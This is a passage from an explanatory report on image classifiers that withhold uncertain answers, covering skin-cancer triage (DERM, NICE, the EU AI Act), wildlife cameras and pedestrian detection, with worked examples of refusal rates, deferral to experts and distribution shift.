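Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where the pᵢ are the scores. Two scores of 0.5 give an entropy of 1, while scores of 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.08. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar images, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

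The methods that detect ambiguity can fail completely on unfamiliar images. Most classifiers learn where the boundaries between classes lie, not what the training images have in common. A photograph of a coffee stain may lie far on the mole side of the boundary between mole and melanoma, and score 0.99 for "mole". The scores must add up to 1, so unless the designer provided a class for other objects, no combination of scores can indicate that the picture shows neither.

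An image can also be unfamiliar to the classifier even when it is within the operating conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with traffic signs. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the operating conditions. A rare European sign lies inside them, but the training data may contain too few examples. The model may also fail to learn a particular sign because the settings that gave the best overall score work poorly for that sign. The monitor should refuse in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A car that meets Chinese signs is being used outside the region it was developed for, whereas the other two failures call for more pictures or better training.

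In a covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the correct label for any given image does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a model trained on daytime pictures and used at night. A loose camera mount can also cause a covariate shift. One refusal may mean little, but engineers can take a rising refusal rate as a warning that an assumption in the safety case no longer holds. Hodge and colleagues, who belong to the York group, therefore treat these monitors as part of a safety case rather than an alternative to it.

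### Counting correct, wrong and withheld answers

A fail-controlled classifier is a classifier combined with a mechanism that can withhold its answers. Each image leads to a correct answer, a wrong answer or a refusal, so the three shares add up to 1. For the invented skin classifier above,

0.588 correct + 0.012 wrong + 0.400 refused = 1.

Without refusals, 0.100 of its answers would have been wrong. Of the 0.400 it refused, 0.100 − 0.012 = 0.088 would have been wrong answers and 0.312 would have been correct. The mechanism caught 88% of the errors, but only 22% of its refusals (0.088 / 0.400) prevented an error.

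That 22% is also the break-even point for refusals. If all errors are equally harmful, the refusals prevent 0.088 times the harm of an error and add 0.400 times the harm of a refusal. They are therefore worthwhile only if a refusal does less than 22% as much harm as an error.

*Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, a longer study by Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues from the same group, describes nine designs. The simplest for images refuses whenever the highest score is below 0.8. Another uses a second model to check the input for anomalies, and a "safety wrapper" refuses if either check finds a problem. More elaborate designs use several classifiers, either running them in turn until one is confident enough or running them all and taking a vote.

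The researchers tested these designs on photographs of flowers, food and facial expressions. They rotated or recoloured some of the test pictures, added noise to others, and altered some specifically to cause errors. On the facial expressions, a safety wrapper caught almost 90% of the errors of VGG11, an image network. But on the flowers, only 30% to 40% of the refusals by the score threshold and the safety wrapper were needed. The input check alone refused few food pictures and caught few errors.

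It did much better on sensor readings from metro trains, where the researchers had left one type of fault, an oil leak, out of the training data. Errors fell from 12.6% to almost zero, and nearly all the refusals were needed, evidently because the unfamiliar data stood out clearly. The fixed threshold of 0.8 was useless with the metro classifier, a decision tree whose confidence is always 100%, so developers have to set the threshold separately for each classifier.

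### The SPROUT wrapper

*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents SPROUT, open-source software that adds refusals to an existing classifier. After the classifier labels an image and gives its scores, SPROUT calculates several measures of uncertainty. A second classifier, the adjudicator, uses them to predict whether the label is wrong. If the adjudicator predicts an error, SPROUT withholds the label.

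The version for images uses five measures:

- how far the highest score falls short of 1
- the entropy of the scores
- agreement with one other network
- agreement with a group of five other networks
- the difference between the image and an autoencoder's copy

SPROUT doesn't need access to the original classifier's internals, which would suit a hospital that buys a commercial product. But the last three measures need training images, and the hospital may not have any.

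Khokhar and colleagues tested SPROUT on 35 data sets, of which 31 contain tables of numbers, such as records of network traffic. The other four contain small pictures of objects and animals, facial expressions, food and flowers. For each test, the adjudicator learned from three of the picture collections and then predicted errors on the fourth, so it could not rely on memorising which pictures were difficult.

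The results varied greatly. On food, the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. On the objects and animals, SPROUT caught almost all errors with relatively few refusals. On flowers and facial expressions, it reduced errors only slightly. None of the collections consists of skin lesions, street scenes or pictures from wildlife cameras, so these results do not show how well SPROUT would work on such images.

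Agreement with the five other networks contributed most to the adjudicator's decisions, with a weight of 48%. All five are newer than AlexNet, which makes the AlexNet result open to question. A developer who has them could use one as the main classifier or let all six vote, and might then have fewer errors to catch. The autoencoder, the only measure designed mainly for unfamiliar images, had a weight of 9%, and Khokhar and colleagues warn that it may struggle with complex pictures. The image tests therefore support SPROUT mainly as a way to catch ordinary errors, and are weak evidence that it would recognise when an image shows something entirely new.

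SPROUT also makes image classification take about five times as long. If a car's classifier needs 10 milliseconds per frame, it would need 50 with SPROUT. A camera taking 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds, so the car would need a faster computer or a simpler monitor that uses only the scores. Khokhar and colleagues note that the score-based measures take almost no time, though dropping the others may let more errors through.

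### What happens after a refusal

Refusing to answer makes a system safer only if there is a better option than guessing. A skin clinic has time to take a new photograph or ask a dermatologist. Joren and colleagues propose a classifier that needs less of the dermatologist's time. It first estimates whether certain features are present, such as dots or irregular blood vessels, and then calculates the probability of melanoma from those features. In their illustration, the result is 62%, which is below the 90% threshold for answering. After an expert confirms two features, the classifier can answer.

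The calculation weights the melanoma probability for each possible combination of features by how likely that combination is. In this invented example, dots have a probability of 0.8 and irregular vessels 0.5.

| Features present | Probability of this combination | Probability of melanoma if so |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Dots only | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Vessels only | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.60 |
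| Neither | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.05 |

The overall probability is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 64.5%. The system first prompts the expert to check the feature that should change this figure most, here the vessels. If the expert sees irregular vessels, the probability rises to 88%, which is still too low for the classifier to flag the lesion. If the expert also sees dots, the probability rises to 95% and the classifier flags it.

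The method assumes that experts are always right about the features and that the features capture everything in the photograph that is relevant to the diagnosis. The second assumption is doubtful for melanoma, because a dermatologist may notice something that isn't among the features.

Cars have much less time. Zoppi and colleagues suggest that a car unsure about a road sign could check its satellite position or alert the driver, and that a pedestrian detector's refusal would probably trigger emergency braking. But as with phantom stop signs, a car that braked hard for every doubtful frame would be undriveable. A more practical response would be to slow down first and brake hard only if the uncertainty persists or another sensor confirms an obstacle. A car whose brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only 5 metres from 30 km/h. A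 slower car also gets more pictures of whatever is ahead before reaching it.

Stopping isn't always safe either. A car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. This approach suits trains better. Their components exchange regular messages, and if one sends none for several cycles, the system treats it as faulty and can stop the train.

Ordinary detection software discards boxes with low confidence scores, which amounts to deciding that nothing is there. A detector that can refuse needs a third category, "possibly a pedestrian", that makes the car drive more cautiously. This doesn't help if the detector draws no box around a person, because there is then no answer to withhold. Only a check of the whole image or another sensor could reveal the miss.

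Wildlife photographs can wait for an expert to review them. SpeciesNet, which Google released as open-source software in 2025, first looks for animals in a camera's pictures and then suggests a species. If no species scores highly enough, it can combine the scores of related species and give a broader label. For example, a picture might score 0.45 for red deer and 0.40 for sika deer. Neither score is high enough to name the species, but the two belong to the same genus and together score 0.85, so the system can name the genus and leave the species to an ecologist. The genus is often enough for a count of large herbivores, but not for a study of whether sika are displacing red deer.

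The best threshold depends on how much time the reviewers have and what they are looking for. In an invented example, a project has 100,000 photographs, and a person takes five seconds to label each one.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong labels | Time for human labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 2% | 1,400 | 42 hours |
| 0.7 | 85% | 4% | 3,400 | 21 hours |

The lower threshold saves 21 hours and adds 2,000 wrong labels. That may be acceptable for common deer but not for lynx, which appear in only 40 pictures, since a few dozen false lynx would ruin the count. A project looking for lynx should have a person check every picture with even a modest lynx score. It should also keep the refused pictures. Many will be dark or blurred, so discarding them would make nocturnal animals seem rarer than they are.

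### Refusing too often

A classifier that refuses every image never gives a wrong answer. Critics of this view say a developer can exploit this by making the classifier refuse so often that the system looks safe while people do nearly all the work. Khokhar and colleagues' tests of fail-controlled classifiers show how this can happen. The table compares two safety wrappers for detecting attacks in network traffic, one around a simple statistical model (logistic regression) and one around a set of decision trees (a random forest).

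| | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without refusals | 24.5% | 12.3% |
| Correct with refusals | 22.8% | 75.2% |
| Wrong with refusals | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Refused | 76.1% | 22.3% |
| Selective risk | 4.6% | 3.2% |

Logistic regression refuses three-quarters of the inputs, and when it does answer, it is wrong more often than the random forest. Yet its wrong answers make up less than half as large a share of all inputs, because it answers so few. A developer who reported only the fall in errors, from 24.5% to 1.1%, would make the worse system look better.

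Supporters accept that a system has to answer often enough to be useful, and Hendrickx and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the refusal rate. Chow's rule is a stricter test because it assigns a penalty to every refusal. At 0.3 per referral, referring all 1,000 of the clinic's patients would give a total penalty of 300. The classifier from the earlier sections never refused, and its 282 false alarms and 3 misses gave a total of 342. On these figures, the clinic would do better to send every patient to a dermatologist, if it had enough dermatologists.

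A classifier that can refuse should therefore be required to do better than referring everybody. The classifier that answered 600 times and made 12 errors has a cost of 120 for its 400 referrals, plus the cost of the errors. The total is 132 if all 12 errors are false alarms, but it rises to 360 if they are all misses, which is worse than referring everybody. The classifier does better than referring everybody only if no more than 8 of the 12 errors are misses.

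A classifier that passes may still refuse some people far more often than others. If it answers for 65% of patients with light skin and 10% of those with dark skin, and one patient in ten has dark skin, its overall coverage is still almost 60%. The refusals may protect patients with dark skin from unreliable answers, but those patients will wait longer if dermatologists are scarce. Developers should therefore report coverage, like sensitivity, separately for each group.

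## The view that a person must keep the decision

A classifier that can refuse still decides every case it doesn't refuse. Supporters of the fourth view object to this wherever a mistake could kill or seriously harm somebody. They accept software that measures, sorts and warns, but they want a doctor to discharge the patient and a person in charge of the car. The view matters less for wildlife photographs, because an ecologist can correct a wrong label later.

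### Context, questions and responsibility

A photograph of a mole leaves out much of what a doctor would consider. HealthDay's *AI Tool Helps Doctors Spot Skin Cancer* (2026) describes a Mayo Clinic study of DEXI, a system that scores lesions from 0 to 10 by their appearance. DEXI identified almost 94% of skin cancers and ruled out about 75% of harmless lesions. But its score does not include the patient's age, medication or history of melanoma, and Jenny Link, the study's senior researcher, says that doctors should not use it on its own.

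Such facts can change the right decision. Suppose the chance of cancer is 3% based on the picture alone, and the patient's history multiplies the odds by five (an invented figure). The odds rise from 3:97 to 15:97, a 13% chance. The clinic's threshold is 4.8%, so the doctor should now flag a lesion that they would have cleared based on the picture alone.

This argument is strongest for things that only an examination reveals, because a developer could also give the patient's history to the software. A dermatologist who meets the patient can compare the mole with the patient's other moles and check the rest of the skin. Clinical experts told NICE that full-body examinations can reveal additional lesions, but conceded that services are too stretched to do them. A dermatologist who remotely reviews the same photograph as the software loses much of this advantage.

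People can also answer questions and reconsider their judgments. A patient can ask a doctor why a mole looks harmless, and the doctor can reconsider if the patient mentions that it bled last week. DEXI lists features that contributed to its score, such as asymmetry and colour, but the patient cannot add to them.

Another argument concerns responsibility. A doctor who carelessly discharges a patient may lose the right to practise, but nobody can discipline a classifier, and its maker may blame the hospital for using it wrongly. Better accuracy doesn't answer this argument, so some supporters would keep a person in charge however well the software performs. However, that person may take the blame without having had much control. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber, although Uber's engineers had designed the car to delay its braking. A dermatologist who had to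 approve hundreds of labels a day could be in a similar position.

### What British dermatologists have asked for

The British Association of Dermatologists takes a more limited position. When NICE conditionally approved DERM in May 2025, the association recommended that "all patients should have some input from a dermatologist" until further evidence was available, according to The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*. "Some input" could mean a quick look at a photograph, and the recommendation would lapse once the evidence was good enough. The association was therefore objecting mainly to the state of the evidence, and did not claim that software should never discharge a patient.

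The British Association of Dermatologists has long been open to AI, and in a position statement (2021) it welcomed properly regulated AI that improves care. In its comment on NICE's draft guidance on DERM, included in the *Diagnostics Consultation Document*, the association said AI has "huge potential" but described health professionals as providing "the essential human element of care". It also warned against introducing a new model of care without thoroughly evaluating its effects on the whole patient pathway.

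Two months after the approval, the British Association of Dermatologists published a report on AI. In the press release, *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK's most common cancer* (2025), the association asked for clearer regulation, more diverse data and better staff training. Rubeta Matin, who chairs its AI working party, said dermatologists were keen to see whether AI could safely reduce the number of patients who don't need to be seen. In the release, the association neither repeated nor withdrew the recommendation that a dermatologist be involved in every case.

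Clinicians who had used DERM held similar views. In interviews cited by NICE, many of the 18 NHS staff found it reassuring that a professional checked the software's results, but accepted that this check could eventually be removed if the data supported it. The lay members of NICE's committee were more cautious. They preferred face-to-face assessment and worried that patients cleared by software alone might not trust the result and would go back to their GP.

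### The oversight duty in EU law

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

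- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

Article 14 requires people to approve each decision only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 has no similar rule for medical diagnoses, so a hospital that let a classifier discharge patients could plausibly comply if staff monitored the cancers it missed, could overrule individual results and could switch it off.

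Courts will not test this reading for some time. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. The Act does not bind hospitals in England, and cars mostly come under separate vehicle-approval laws.

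### Which cases reach a person

"Keeping a person in charge" can describe very different arrangements. The table compares five.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | Time to decide | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist reviews every case | Every patient's photographs and referral notes | Days | All patients wait |
| Dermatologist reviews flagged cases | The same, but only for lesions the classifier flags | Days | Flagged patients wait; cleared patients have gone home |
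| Dermatologist reviews refused cases | The same, but only for lesions the classifier won't label | Days | Refused patients wait; the clinic acts on all other labels |
| Driver takes over | The road, possibly after looking away from it | Seconds | The car slows down and stops |
| Remote assistant answers the car's question | Camera images and the question | As long as the car can safely wait | The car stays where it is and may block the road |

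A dermatologist who reviews only flagged lesions can correct false alarms but not misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the dermatologist would review 339 cases and not see the three cancers that the classifier had cleared. Reviewing all 1,000 could catch those three, but takes about three times as many reviews. Reviewing only the lesions that a classifier refuses has the same weakness. With the classifier that refused 400 lesions and answered 600, the dermatologist would not see the 12 errors among its answers.

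Even when the dermatologist sees the case, the label can influence the decision. One clinician told NICE's consultation that it was difficult to tell a patient that no treatment was needed after DERM had classified the lesion as high-risk. The clinician thought biopsies at that hospital had probably increased as a result.

On the road, time is the main limit. UN rules for cars that keep their lane automatically give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 100 km/h, the car covers about 280 metres in that time. Ten seconds may be enough when a car is approaching the end of the motorway section for which it is approved. But when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car is just over two seconds away and has to brake without waiting for a person to decide.

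A remote assistant usually answers a question, such as whether a row of cones closes the lane, while the car keeps control of its own steering and brakes. This works only when the car can wait for an answer. If the detector has missed a pedestrian altogether, nothing prompts the software to send a question.

With automatic emergency braking, the driver is already paying attention and the software acts only as a backup, so supporters of human authority have little reason to object to it.

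### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold sends cases to a person regardless of how well that person can judge them. Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) propose such a rule in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*. The rule accepts a label only if the classifier's scores for the image are closer to the average scores for that class than the scores of any known misclassified image are. All other images go to a human operator, even if the operator is worse than the classifier at labelling such images.

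Learning to defer takes the person's ability into account. Each training example consists of an image, its correct label and the label that a particular expert gave it. The network has one output for each class and an extra output for "defer", and all the scores add up to 1. A common loss function for training it is

L = −log s(correct class) − e × log s(defer),

where s is a score and e is 1 if the expert was right about this image and 0 if not. When the expert was right, training pushes up the scores of both the correct class and "defer". When the expert was wrong, it pushes up only the correct class. With enough data, "defer" gets the highest score when

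P(expert is right about this image) > P(the likeliest class is correct).

For example, suppose the most likely class has a 70% chance of being correct and the expert has an 80% chance. An ideally trained network would give them scores of 0.7 / 1.8 = 0.39 and 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.44, so it would defer to the expert. The designer can subtract a penalty for the expert's time from the left side of the inequality.

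The next table shows invented accuracies for a classifier and two dermatologists.

| Lesion | Classifier | Dermatologist A | Dermatologist B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brown mole | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| Pale lesion | 70% | 88% | 65% |
| Lesion on scarred skin | 60% | 55% | 80% |

A classifier with a 75% confidence threshold would send pale lesions and lesions on scars to whoever was on duty. A system trained to decide when to defer to dermatologist A would send her the pale lesions but label the lesions on scars itself. One trained for dermatologist B would do the opposite. If the three kinds of lesion were equally common, replacing the threshold with the system trained for the dermatologist on duty would raise overall accuracy from 79.7% to 81.3% with A and from 80.3% to 82.0% with B.

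These gains are small, and the data they need is hard to collect. If dermatologist A had labelled only 20 pale lesions with confirmed diagnoses, her accuracy of 88% would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. The records go out of date as she gains experience and are of little use when a new colleague takes over. The basic method also treats all errors as equally bad, so a developer would have to give missed melanomas more weight.

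The software also conflicts more deeply with the fourth view, because it chooses who makes each decision. It would keep the lesions on scars away from dermatologist A because she is right less often. Someone who judges by outcomes would approve, since 60% is better than 55%, but someone who believes that a doctor must answer for the diagnosis would approve only if A could overrule the software.

### Asking a person about visible features

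Joren and colleagues call their design from the previous section, in which an expert checks features such as dots when the classifier is unsure about a lesion, a "conceptual safeguard".

One model estimates which features are present, and a second turns them into a probability of melanoma. Developers train the second model on the true features rather than the first model's estimates. Otherwise it might learn to compensate for the first model's mistakes, and replacing an estimate with an expert's correct answer could make the diagnosis worse.

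To choose which feature to ask about, the system calculates how much the answer is likely to change the result:

gain = q × (1 − q) × (f₁ − f₀)².

Here q is the probability that the feature is present, f₁ is the probability of melanoma if it is, and f₀ is the probability of melanoma if it isn't. The gain is low if the system is already nearly certain whether the feature is present, or if the feature hardly affects the diagnosis.

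In the previous section's invented example, the probability was 0.8 for dots, 0.5 for irregular blood vessels and 64.5% for melanoma. The probability of melanoma would rise to 88% if the expert saw irregular vessels and fall to 41% if not, so the gain from asking about vessels is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.47² = 0.055. It would rise to 72.5% if the expert saw dots and fall to 32.5% if not, so the gain from asking about dots is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.40² = 0.026. The expert should therefore check the vessels first.

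The answers aren't always enough for a diagnosis. In the illustration by Joren and colleagues, two confirmed features were enough. But in the invented example, if an expert found dots but no irregular vessels, the probability would be 50%, and a dermatologist would have to make the whole diagnosis.

A clinic can also let the software prepare a list of questions for a whole batch of photographs, so that nobody has to sit beside the system while it works. The software picks the photograph and feature with the highest gain, subtracts the cost of that check from a budget, and repeats until the budget runs out. Some checks may not need a specialist. Joren and colleagues suggest that a non-expert could confirm that a bird has red wings, though naming its species might take an expert.

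They tested the method on a public collection of skin photographs with 17 yes-or-no features. One task was to recognise melanoma, and the other was to recognise either melanoma or basal cell carcinoma. The table shows the share of images on which the system gave an answer, first without human checks and then with a budget of 20%, which appears to mean a fifth of all possible feature checks, or three or four per image.

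| Confidence required | Melanoma, no checks | Melanoma, with checks | Either cancer, no checks | Either cancer, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 14% | 73% | 37% | 39% |
| 85% | 14% | 100% | 37% | 85% |
| 80% | 34% | 100% | 37% | 85% |

For melanoma the gain in coverage is large, but at 90% confidence for either cancer, the checks hardly helped. At 80% confidence, an ordinary classifier that skipped the features answered on 87% of the images in that task with no human help. Choosing the questions carefully seems worthwhile. In a test on flycatchers at 95% confidence, coverage was 63.5% when the system chose its questions at random and 84.6% when it used the gain formula.

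This is encouraging evidence about the calculation but weak evidence about clinics. The researchers used the collection's existing labels as the experts' answers, so no expert took part. The melanoma percentages are consistent with a test set of only 70 images, in which the researchers had made melanomas as common as other lesions. The method also treats missed melanomas and false alarms as equally serious. At 90% confidence, it clears a lesion with up to a 10% chance of being melanoma, whereas the clinic's cost matrix allowed clearing only when that chance was below 1.5%.

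The expert does not keep the decision either. She reports what she can see, and the software turns her answers into a diagnosis. If she thinks the mole looks wrong for a reason that isn't among the 17 features, she has no way to report it. A hospital that wanted a doctor to remain in charge would have to give the doctor the right to overrule the result.

### The case for letting software discharge patients

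Advocates of autonomous triage reply that a dermatologist's time is too scarce to spend on every harmless mole. In its comments to NICE, Skin Analytics said that there were more than 680,000 urgent skin cancer referrals in 2023, that the number was growing by 11% a year, and that about a quarter of consultant dermatology posts were vacant. Training a new specialist takes at least seven years. NHS England added that remote review doesn't solve the problem, because it uses the same clinicians who see patients face to face.

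The delays affect people with cancer too. Skin Analytics says that a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas (another potentially dangerous skin cancer) are found in patients on non-urgent waiting lists, where people may wait up to a year. So doctors who spend time confirming that moles are harmless have less time for patients who may have an undiagnosed cancer.

Skin Analytics has argued this way for years. In December 2022, the British Association of Dermatologists wrote a letter about AI and urgent referrals. The company's *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) called the letter factually incorrect or potentially misleading. Its *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023) pointed out that 17,454 urgent patients had waited more than four weeks for a first assessment in a single quarter.

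Some evidence about human review supports their case. NICE cites an estimate that, if DERM finds 95% of cancers on its own, adding a professional's review could raise this to about 98%. But at two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM recommended. In the example of 1,000 patients, where the classifier finds 95% of cancers and clears 661 people, review would find about two more cancers. At the lower overturn rate, it would also keep 264 people in the urgent pathway, nearly all of them healthy.

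Doctors could instead spend this time on other patients. If each review takes five minutes and each of the 264 people needs a half-hour appointment, the total is about 187 hours, enough for 374 appointments with patients on the non-urgent list. If one in 200 of those patients had cancer, the appointments would find about two cancers, as many as the review. But doctors would probably have found those cancers later anyway, whereas a patient who has gone home with a missed melanoma may not come back for a long time. The comparison therefore depends on the assumed times and on how long the non-urgent patients would otherwise wait.

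Skin Analytics (2026) expects the rollout in South East England to free 13,500 consultant hours a year, which it equates to 27,000 appointments, or half an hour each. A quick look at a photograph takes much less time. NICE puts the cost of a remote review by NHS staff at £8.20, enough for only a few minutes of a consultant's time. If a brief look were enough to satisfy the dermatologists' association, the cost of its recommendation would depend mainly on how many healthy patients the reviewers called in.

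NHS England proposed a compromise in its comments to NICE. After each hospital introduced DERM, a clinician would review its results for a limited period, until the hospital had enough data to stop. A clinician in rural East Anglia described doing roughly this. The clinician's hospital had used DERM since October 2021 and knew of four missed cancers among almost 9,000 cases. In September 2024, its dermatologists stopped reviewing lesions DERM labelled benign so they could concentrate on patients more likely to have cancer.

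## Whether test results hold on new roads, patients and places

When dermatologists at the hospital in East Anglia stopped reviewing benign labels, they had almost 9,000 of the hospital's own cases to judge the software by. A hospital that adopts the same software because of results from elsewhere has to assume that its patients and photographs resemble those in the tests. Supporters of the outcome view make this assumption when they expect a good record to continue in a new place, and so do people who use a test report as evidence in a safety case.

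Developers often test a classifier on a random sample held out from the same collection as the training images. The score then measures how well the classifier handles more pictures from the same places, but not how well it handles distribution shift, when the images it receives in use differ from those used for training and testing.

### Rulers and ink marks

Doctors often lay a ruler beside a mole that worries them, or mark the skin with ink before surgery. Photographs of melanomas are therefore more likely than those of ordinary moles to contain a ruler or ink, and a network can reduce its training loss by learning to recognise them. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The classifier relies on a feature that tends to accompany the correct label in the training images but is not a sign of the disease.

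Suppose a ruler appears in 80% of a hospital's melanoma photographs and 20% of its photographs of harmless moles. The rule "a ruler means melanoma" is then right for 80% of the hospital's images, in both the training set and the test set. In a clinic where nobody uses rulers, it misses every melanoma. A real network would also use features of the lesion, so it would miss fewer, but the hospital's test score would not reveal the problem.

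In 2019, Julia Winkler and colleagues at Heidelberg University tested a commercial classifier on photographs of 107 harmless moles, with and without surgical ink on the skin. It correctly classified 84% as harmless without ink, but only 46% with it. A dermatologist can correct these false alarms, but it is more dangerous if a melanoma scores too low because nobody has marked it yet.

Poor photographs also cause errors. Maron, Schlager and colleagues published a test for this in 2021, in *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*. It contains 319 dermoscopic photographs of melanomas and moles with biopsy results, artificially degraded copies, and copies with small changes that test whether a classifier's label stays the same. The correct labels are secret, so developers have to submit their answers for marking. All four networks the researchers tried were susceptible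 to both kinds of alteration. These networks are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current products. Classifiers can also still use many shortcuts on this test, because features such as a ruler beside a mole remain in the blurred copies.

### Darker skin, other cameras and missing diagnoses

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* combines 18 studies. Accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin, and it fell substantially in community settings and on smartphone photographs. The drop on smartphone photographs is a reason to ask for separate results from DERM's new smartphone version.

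There is little recent evidence on skin tone. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* lists a 2025 study in which Patel Housley and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and found it significantly less accurate at recognising melanoma on darker skin. But ChatGPT-4o is a general chatbot, so this is weak evidence about a classifier built for skin lesions. Developers often can't check their own systems for this problem because large collections of skin images lack skin-tone labels, as *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* points out. The usual scale, Fitzpatrick skin type, was designed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, not its colour.

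The usual summary figures can easily hide a failure in a small group. The table shows invented results for 10,000 urgent referrals. The classifier clears 70% of harmless lesions in both groups.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Cancers | 540 | 5 | 545 |
| Cancers found | 524 | 3 | 527 |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 60% | 96.7% |
| Patients cleared | 5,938 | 699 | 6,637 |
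| Negative predictive value | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

A patient with darker skin who has cancer is about 13 times as likely to be sent home as one with lighter skin. The overall sensitivity still looks good because nearly all the cancers are in the larger group. Reporting negative predictive value separately for each group doesn't reveal the problem either, because cancer is so rare among the patients with darker skin that clearing them is nearly always right. NICE's extra review for black and brown skin could catch this kind of failure.

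Diagnoses that are missing from the training data are also missing from most test sets. If a developer has no photographs of Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and fast-growing skin cancer, the classifier must assign these tumours to another class. If that class is another cancer, the patient still sees a dermatologist, but if it is benign, the patient goes home. The reported sensitivity is the same in both cases because the test set contains no such tumours.

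### Pedestrians in the dark

IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reported that cars with automatic pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but found no difference at night on roads without streetlights. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in the dark, so the system had no measurable benefit in some of the conditions where pedestrians most need it.

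Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 car models at IIHS. Each car approached a crossing at 40 km/h in the dark while an adult mannequin moved across it. The researchers varied the street lighting and the mannequin's clothes. The car hit the mannequin in 59% of the 167 runs. The Subaru Forester hit it in one of 53 runs, the Honda CR-V in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table shows how much speed the Mazda, with its headlights dipped, lost on average before impact. The highest lighting level, 20 lux, is the level US federal guidance recommends for crossings.

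| Mannequin's clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| White | About 34% | About 34% | About 34% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strips were on the limbs and joints, where they help human drivers recognise a moving person. Neither the Mazda nor the Honda slowed down for them at any lighting level, and the Honda did not slow down for the reflective jacket either. Kidd and Spivey suspect that bright strips on black clothes break up the human outline. Strips on fluorescent material, which road workers wear, may work better. Three cars are also too few to represent the market. Still, the Subaru's results show that the conditions were not impossibly hard.

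Kidd and Spivey also warn that standard test mannequins may encourage carmakers to design for the mannequin. Official braking tests like those in the US rule could have the same problem, because a mannequin in standard clothes on a test track represents very few of the people and conditions a car will meet on the road. A car can pass the test in darkness and still fail to respond to someone dressed differently.

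### Hidden legs, children and skin tone

Researchers can test detectors on far more people by using street photographs. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on pictures of almost 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 25%, the detectors missed 22% of the pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 21 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, compared with 12 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 5 for part of the face. This fits the experiment by Burton and colleagues described earlier, in which parts of a network responded mainly to people's legs, and adds evidence of actual misses, which their experiment lacked. People whose legs are hidden are often hidden in other ways too, so hidden legs alone don't account for the full 21 points.

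The detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than people facing the camera (by 3 points) or facing away (by 6). A person crossing the road is usually side-on to the car. The differences were in the same direction for people who appeared large in the picture, so distance doesn't explain them.

Children are harder to detect than adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled over 20,000 pedestrians in four image collections as adults or children and tested eight research detectors. They left out people who were very small in the picture or largely hidden.

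| | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| By day | 19% | 41% |
| At night | 38% | 63% |
| Overall | 24% | 44% |

The night figure for children is uncertain because the percentages imply that only 71 children appeared in the night pictures. A better detector doesn't necessarily close the gap. The two best of the eight detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, each missed only about 5% of adults but more than 26% of children, so a child was about five times as likely as an adult to go undetected. Li and colleagues think size is part of the reason, since a child takes up fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. The remedy depends on the cause, and could be a sharper camera or more pictures of children.

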